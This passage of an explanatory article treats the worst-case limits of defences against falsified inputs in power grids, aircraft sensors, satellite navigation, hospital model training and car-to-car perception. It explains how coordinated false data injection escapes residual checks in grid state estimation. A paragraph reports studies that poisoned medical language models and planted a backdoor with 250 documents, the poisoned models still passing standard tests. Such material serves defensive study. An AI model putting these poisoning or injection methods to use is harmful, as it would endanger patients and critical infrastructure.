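where Hᵢ is row i of H and σᵢ is the standard deviation of the noise in measurement i. The smallest value of this sum is the residual. The control centre raises an alarm if the residual exceeds a threshold, often one that honest noise would exceed 5% of the time.

Suppose three substations are connected in a triangle by identical lines. The flow from 1 to 2 plus the flow from 2 to 3 must equal the flow from 1 to 3. Readings of 30, 20 and 50 megawatts satisfy this equation. If an adversary changes the first reading to 40, the equation fails. With a noise level of 1 megawatt, the residual is about 33, far above the 5% threshold of 3.84. But if the adversary also changes the third reading to 60, the equation holds again and the residual is zero. Substation 1 now appears to send out 100 megawatts instead of 80.

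Yao Liu, Peng Ning and Michael Reiter drew attention to this weakness in 2009. The proof takes two lines. Suppose the adversary adds Hc to the measurements, for any vector c:

1. For every x, (z + Hc) − H(x + c) = z − Hx.
2. The smallest possible residual is therefore the same as before, and the estimate moves from x to x + c.

No choice of threshold helps, because the attack leaves the residual unchanged. An adversary who can alter every measurement for which Hc is nonzero can make the estimate wrong by any amount.

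The number of measurements that must be falsified to escape detection depends on the grid's layout. Suppose each line has one flow meter and there are no other measurements. In the triangle, any consistent change affects at least two meters, so a single false reading is detectable. But if a line is the only link between two parts of a grid, it belongs to no loop, and its meter can't be checked against the others. In a grid without loops, the flow readings always fit some state, so the residual test can't detect any false readings.

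*Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection* (Xiao and Weng, 2026) extends the argument to the full nonlinear equations of alternating current. The residual measures how far the readings are from the nearest physically possible set, so false readings pass if they are physically possible or close enough to it. This limit does not depend on how the adversary found the false readings or how much they know. It also applies to detectors that use machine learning to estimate the same distance.

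*From Cycle Space to Cycle Manifold* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) determines how much an adversary must know to find every undetectable change when the flow on every line is measured without noise. In the linear model, it is necessary and sufficient to know which lines form loops and the relative electrical properties of the lines within each connected group of loops. The adversary needs neither the absolute values nor any data on lines outside loops. A similar result holds for the nonlinear equations under further conditions.

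An attacker with incomplete knowledge of the grid may still be able to find some undetectable changes to the measurements. Keeping grid data secret may therefore make an attack harder, but it does not guarantee protection in the worst case.

### Protected measurements

The two-line proof also shows which measurements to protect. Protection restores the guarantee exactly when the protected measurements make the grid observable, meaning that they determine the state on their own. If the adversary can alter all the other measurements, an attack that leaves the residual unchanged must have Hc equal to zero at every protected meter. When the protected meters determine the state, only c = 0 satisfies this condition, so the estimate does not move. Otherwise, some nonzero c also satisfies it, and the adversary can use that c to shift the estimate unnoticed. With noise, small changes can go unnoticed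 even when the protected meters determine the state.

For flow meters in the linear model, the lines with protected meters must connect all the nodes. In the triangle, any two lines are enough. A standard test grid with 14 nodes and 20 lines needs at least 13 protected meters, so the adversary may control at most seven.

Fewer protected meters are enough if the adversary can falsify at most f of the unprotected ones. Without noise, every change of state that the protected meters miss must affect more than f unprotected meters for the system to detect falsification, and more than 2f for it to recover the true state.

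Which meters are protected matters as well as how many. Protecting only the first gauge on the pipe would not have helped, since it reads 60 bar in both states. Protecting the first two would have been enough to tell the states apart, but the error in estimates based on their readings grows with distance along the pipe. If each gauge is accurate to about 0.1 bar, the estimate for the far end is accurate only to about 0.5 bar. Protecting the first and last gauges instead makes that estimate accurate to about 0.1 bar.

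Protection must also cover the whole path from the physical quantity to the control centre. Fawzi and colleagues note that an adversary can falsify a reading in the sensor or on its way to the receiver. Digital signatures prevent changes to a message in transit, but a compromised sensor can sign a false reading.

Operators can also use knowledge that an adversary lacks. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Cycle-Space Informed Detection of Autoencoded Blind False Data Injection Attacks*, consider an adversary who has to infer the grid's structure from past measurements. The inference is imperfect, so the false data slightly violate the physical constraints. The operator knows the grid's loops and can use them to check for these violations, even without precise data on the lines. The method worked in simulations on grids with 14 to 118 nodes. It offers no protection against an adversary who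 knows the constraints exactly.

Li and colleagues mention the cyberattack of 29 December 2025 on the Polish power grid as an example of a stealthy and sophisticated threat, but they do not report that it falsified any measurements. The attack shows that grids are real targets. Without evidence that false readings reached a state estimator and went undetected, it should not count as a case of false data passing a residual test.

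An attack that disables equipment or cuts its connection differs from falsification because the operator can see which readings are missing. The operator of the pipe could lose any three of the five gauges and still work out the pressure everywhere, but could correct for only one false gauge.

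## Which safety-critical systems depend on these guarantees?

Aircraft and power grids already use some of these guarantees, but their use in hospitals and in systems that connect cars is mainly confined to research. Engineers designed most of the systems now in service to withstand accidental faults, and several accidents have happened when a fault did not fit their assumptions.

### Air-data sensors

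An airliner's flight computers need measurements of the angle of attack, the angle at which the oncoming air meets the wing. If this angle gets too large, the wing loses lift, so some computers push the nose down automatically. A falsely high reading can therefore make an aircraft dive from level flight.

The Airbus A330 has three units that each supply the angle of attack, the airspeed and other flight data. For most quantities, its computers use the median of the three values, so a single unit that gives false values can do little harm.

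The designers did not use the median for the angle of attack. ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011), an accident report by the Australian Transport Safety Bureau, explains why. Two of the three sensors are close together on the right side of the aircraft. If the aircraft slips sideways through the air, both can be wrong in the same way and outvote the correct sensor on the left. The computers instead averaged the left sensor and one of the right ones, with three safeguards:

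1. If either reading differs from the median of all three by more than a set amount, ignore both and use the last good value for 1.2 seconds.
2. If any reading differs from the median by too much for more than 1 second, stop using that unit's air data for the rest of the flight.
3. After the 1.2 seconds, return to the average of the two current readings, at first without comparing them with the third.

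These rules can handle a sensor that jumps to a wrong value and stays there, one that drifts gradually, and one that produces a single short spike. They fail if a spike ends within a second and another is occurring 1.2 seconds after the first began.

This happened on 7 October 2008 on Qantas Flight 72 from Singapore to Perth, when one unit began sending intermittent false values. According to the investigators' simulations, that unit gave an angle of 50.6° at the critical moment, while the other sensor in the average gave 2.3°. The computers therefore used about 26° and pushed the nose down. For about 1.8 seconds, the pilots' controls had no effect on the aircraft's pitch. The aircraft dropped 650 feet, and the accident injured at least 119 of the 315 people on board, 12 of them seriously. The median would have been close to 2.3°, because the other two units worked normally throughout the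 flight.

The design reviews, tests and simulations had all missed this sequence. A proof that no single faulty unit can cause a dive would have to cover every possible sequence of values, so anyone who attempted one would have found this one.

Redundant computers did not help either. The A330 has three primary flight computers, each with two channels that check each other. Separate teams wrote the software for the two channels, but from the same specification. One computer was in charge during the first dive and another during a second, smaller dive less than three minutes later, and both accepted the false data.

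On the Boeing 737 MAX, a function called MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, part of the tail, to push the nose down when the angle of attack was high. It relied on a single sensor, so it could not tolerate any sensor corruption. False readings activated it on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both aircraft crashed. The crashes killed 346 people, according to Aerospace Manufacturing and Design's *FAA approves Boeing 737 MAX return to service*.

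The US Federal Aviation Administration's review of the aircraft, FAA (2020), explains why the system did not detect that the readings were false. The unit that reads the sensor stops marking its data as valid if a wire breaks, but wrong readings from a bent or badly calibrated sensor still reach the flight computer marked as valid. The first aircraft to crash had a replacement sensor that a repair shop had miscalibrated. Each time the pilots corrected the stabiliser, MCAS could move it again five seconds later.

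The redesigned MCAS compares two sensors. If they differ by more than 5.5° for a set time, it switches off for the rest of the flight. Otherwise it uses the median of the two current readings and the value it used last. The median lies between the two current readings, so if one sensor is accurate, MCAS uses a value at most 5.5° away from it. Two sensors are enough to detect a large error in one of them, but not to determine which is wrong. Detecting the error is sufficient here because the pilots can fly the aircraft without MCAS.

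The new version also limits the harm from false readings that pass the comparison. MCAS can act only once each time the angle becomes high, moves the stabiliser by at most 2.5°, and must leave the pilots enough control to counteract it. These limits matter because MCAS keeps working with one sensor if the other has a detectable fault, and its corruption budget is then zero again. The FAA accepts this because it considers a second independent failure on the same flight extremely improbable.

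### Common causes

Airbus had also considered the possibility of two of the A330's sensors failing in the same way at the same time. The computers would then reject the correct sensor and use the two faulty ones. Airbus judged this extremely improbable, which in aviation means less than once in a billion flight hours.

Such a figure depends heavily on assuming that failures are independent. Suppose each sensor gives wrong readings once in 100,000 flight hours. If failures are independent, two particular sensors fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. But if one failure in 1,000 has a cause that affects both sensors, such as ice or the same maintenance mistake, both fail about once in 100 million hours. That is ten times the permitted rate, and adding a third sensor with the same weakness would not reduce it.

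Flight experience cannot confirm such a low failure rate in time. To show with 95% confidence that a failure happens less than once in a billion hours, a fleet would have to fly about three billion hours without a failure. The A330 and its sister model, the A340, had flown about 28 million hours by the time of the Australian report.

The type of fault that caused the Qantas accident was also unevenly spread across units. The ATSB knew of only three cases in more than 128 million hours of operation, and two of them involved the same unit. This would be very unlikely if every unit were equally prone to the fault. The investigators concluded that a small number of units probably shared a hardware weakness, but they could not identify the trigger.

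Software can be a common cause of failure because many aircraft run the same code. On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 suddenly pitched down while cruising in smooth air and lost about 100 feet. NTSB Reports (2025), an independent archive of US accident reports, lists 22 minor injuries. On 28 November, Airbus (2025) warned that intense solar radiation could corrupt data critical to the flight controls of the A320 family. *Single Event Upset*, from the Belgian solar research centre SIDC, describes the most likely trigger as a high-energy particle changing a single bit in a computer chip. It reports that around 6,000 aircraft were recalled.

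A budget of one corrupted computer may be too small, even though a particle normally hits only one computer at a time. Thousands of aircraft had the weakness that made such a hit dangerous, and a solar storm can raise the rate of particle strikes in many aircraft at once. Castanet's *Airlines work to fix software glitch on A320 aircraft* reports that the EU's aviation safety agency traced the weakness to a software update. According to AeroMorning, computers of the same model with earlier software were not vulnerable.

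FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) warns that the fault could move the elevator, which controls the aircraft's pitch, far enough to make the structure fail. The factual report appeared before the accident investigation had finished, so the particle strike is a likely but unconfirmed cause.

### Satellite navigation

Signals from navigation satellites are so weak when they reach an aircraft that a transmitter on the ground can drown them out (jamming) or imitate them (spoofing). The crew can usually see when a jammed receiver has lost its position, but a spoofed receiver shows a wrong position as if it were correct.

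GPS jamming and spoofing have both grown quickly. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, recorded 57.1 losses of the GPS signal per 1,000 flights in 2025, up from 28.1 in 2021. According to Aviación al Día's *2025 IATA Annual Safety Report* (2026), reports of jamming rose by 67% between 2023 and 2025, and reports of spoofing by 193%. RNT Foundation's *(Here to stay) Spoofing* (2026) gives a European count of about 6,000 spoofing incidents in 2025, a quarter of them during approach, and quotes an estimate that the true number is 50 times as high.

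Two satellite receivers on the same aircraft can pick up the same false signal, so comparing them may not reveal the error. *How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits* (Hunt, 2026) reports that the false position and time also affect clocks, weather radar and the system that warns pilots when they are about to hit the ground. False warnings have become so common in some regions that pilots' representatives fear crews will stop trusting real ones.

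Inertial sensors can check satellite positions independently. They measure acceleration and rotation, and a computer uses these measurements to work out how far the aircraft has moved from a known starting point. They need no outside signal, but their errors accumulate. If the starting position is correct and the inertial position drifts by at most r nautical miles per hour, it is within rt nautical miles of the truth after t hours. If the computer accepts a satellite position only when it lies within rt of the inertial one, a false position that passes is at most 2rt from the truth. (This ignores the small error in genuine satellite positions.) With a drift of one nautical mile per hour, the limit after three hours is 6 nautical miles, or 3 if the crew ignores the satellites.

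The bound fails if the computer keeps correcting the inertial position with satellite data it has accepted. Suppose it does this every minute and accepts differences of up to 0.1 nautical miles. An attacker can then shift the satellite position by another 0.1 nautical miles each minute and pass every check. The error reaches 6 nautical miles after an hour and keeps growing. Manufacturers also usually quote the drift as a limit that holds 95% of the time, so the bound is not strictly a worst-case guarantee.

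An error of several miles may be harmless over an ocean but is far too large for a landing. Crews then need another independent source of position information, such as radio beacons on the ground. In November 2026, around 50 aircraft over the Netherlands had GPS problems for about 20 minutes. IO+'s *GPS disruption affects dozens of aircraft over the Netherlands* (2026) reports that seven of those bound for Amsterdam's Schiphol Airport notified air traffic control and landed safely using other systems. The cause was probably jamming, not spoofing.

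### Hospitals and medical models

When hospitals train a model together, the untrusted inputs are the updates that each hospital sends. Robust aggregation rules can limit the effect of false updates, but many projects may not use one. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues, 2025) describes FedAvg as the most widely used rule. FedAvg takes a weighted average of the updates, so a single Byzantine participant can control the result completely.

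The assumptions behind the robust rules are also doubtful in hospitals. Patients differ between hospitals, and a collaboration as small as the one in Malkani's heart disease experiments can tolerate at most one dishonest participant. The guarantee from Cambus and colleagues assumes that a Byzantine participant cannot take over any of the others, which may not hold if the hospitals use the same records software.

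Shared software can also corrupt several hospitals' records without any intruder. Suppose six of ten hospitals install an update that records blood sugar in millimoles per litre instead of milligrams per decilitre. A normal value of 90 becomes 5, so the model is trained on figures that are too low by a factor of 18. Because the six hospitals' records agree, a vote would favour them over the four hospitals' correct records. Checking the units at each hospital would help more here than a better aggregation rule.

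Language models that answer medical questions have a further untrusted input, the public text used to train them. In an experiment published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, Daniel Alber and colleagues replaced 0.001% of a model's training text with false claims about vaccines. This took about 2,000 articles, whereas 250 documents were enough for a simple backdoor in the study by Souly and colleagues. The model then produced more harmful medical statements, but the experiment's poisoned models did as well as clean ones on standard medical tests, so a hospital that relied on those tests would not have noticed the difference.

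The researchers also checked the models' answers against a database of medical relationships, which caught about 92% of the harmful passages. That figure applies to the false claims they tested. An adversary who knows the database could choose claims it does not cover.

No maker of a medical model in clinical use appears to state a formal corruption budget, such as how many hospitals or training documents may be corrupted. Tertulino et al. and Malkani simulated their attacks and did not test systems used to treat patients.

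### Shared perception between cars

Cars can send one another descriptions of what their sensors detect. These reports could warn a driver or an automated car about a pedestrian hidden behind a lorry. They are untrusted inputs, because a faulty camera may make them wrong or a sender may falsify them.

Digital signatures can show that a report came from a registered car, but not that it is true. A majority vote can guarantee the right answer despite f false reports if at least 2f + 1 cars observe the same place and all the honest ones observe it correctly. To tolerate one false report, at least three cars must be able to see the pedestrian. If cars arrive independently and ten can see the pedestrian on average, at least three can 99.7% of the time. This probability falls to 32% if the average is two, and to 1.4% on a quiet road where the average is 0.5.

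A single attacker may also count as several cars by using several identities, which is called a Sybil attack. Some designs give each car many certificates under different pseudonyms so that nobody can track it. This makes a Sybil attack easy unless the system prevents a car from using several certificates at once.

A car's own sensors can help it check other cars' reports, because an attacker elsewhere on the road cannot easily control them. But those reports are most useful where the car's sensors have no view. The car can still limit the harm from false reports by slowing down gently whenever any report describes a hidden pedestrian, but never speeding up just because other cars report a clear road. An attacker could then delay traffic but could not make the car drive faster than its own sensors justify. Braking hard in response to a single report would be less safe, since a false report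 could cause a collision from behind.

The table compares this vote with the guarantees used in aircraft. Voting among cars is still mainly a research topic, while the two air-data checks and the inertial cross-checks are in service. The bound shown for inertial cross-checks holds only if the computer does not correct the inertial position with untrusted satellite data.

| | Median of three air-data units (ATSB) | Comparison of two sensors (FAA) | Inertial cross-check | Vote among cars |
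|---|---|---|---|---|
| What may be false | Everything one unit reports | Everything one sensor reports | The satellite position after the start | All reports from some of the cars |
| Corruption budget | 1 of 3 units | 1 of 2 sensors | All satellite signals | f of at least 2f + 1 cars |
| Honest inputs | Two correct units | One accurate sensor | Correct start; drift of at most r per hour | Every honest car observes the place correctly |
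| Remaining error | The result lies between the two correct values | At most 5.5°, or the function switches off | At most 2rt after t hours | None |

### Legal and certification requirements

Aviation rules mainly limit the probability of failures. Under the European rules that applied to the A330, a failure that could destroy the aircraft had to have a probability below one in a billion per flight hour, and one that could seriously injure a few people had to be below one in ten million. The Qantas accident was the only known case in 28 million flight hours in which the design flaw affected an aircraft's path, so the ATSB concluded that the flaw was within the permitted range. An aircraft can therefore meet these limits even if false data from a single unit can make it dive.

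The fail-safe principle is closer to a worst-case guarantee because it requires that no single failure cause a catastrophe, which amounts to a corruption budget of one. But manufacturers usually show that they meet this requirement by identifying ways parts can fail and analysing or testing the consequences. This does not cover every possible sequence of false values and can miss one like that on Flight 72. US guidance from 1988 also stated that its methods did not apply directly to software.

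These requirements were written for faults, but European certification rules now also require manufacturers to protect aircraft systems against deliberate electronic interference. The rules rely on a security risk assessment rather than a proof that covers every attack. In the United States, GAO's *Air Travel Communications Threatened by Spoofing and Jamming Concerns* (2026) found that the FAA still had work to do to prevent attacks on aviation communications.

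In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration published draft guidance that lists data poisoning among the threats that manufacturers of medical devices that use AI should consider. The guidance is not binding and does not specify what share of false data a device must withstand.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. Where appropriate, developers must also take measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning. The article does not set a corruption budget or a maximum remaining error, or require a worst-case proof.

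Under the Act as adopted in 2024, these requirements were to start applying in August 2026 for high-risk uses such as recruitment and the control of critical infrastructure, and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028, respectively. Article 15 does not apply directly to aircraft and cars, which have their own EU safety laws, but the EU must take the Act's standards into account when it makes rules on AI under those laws.
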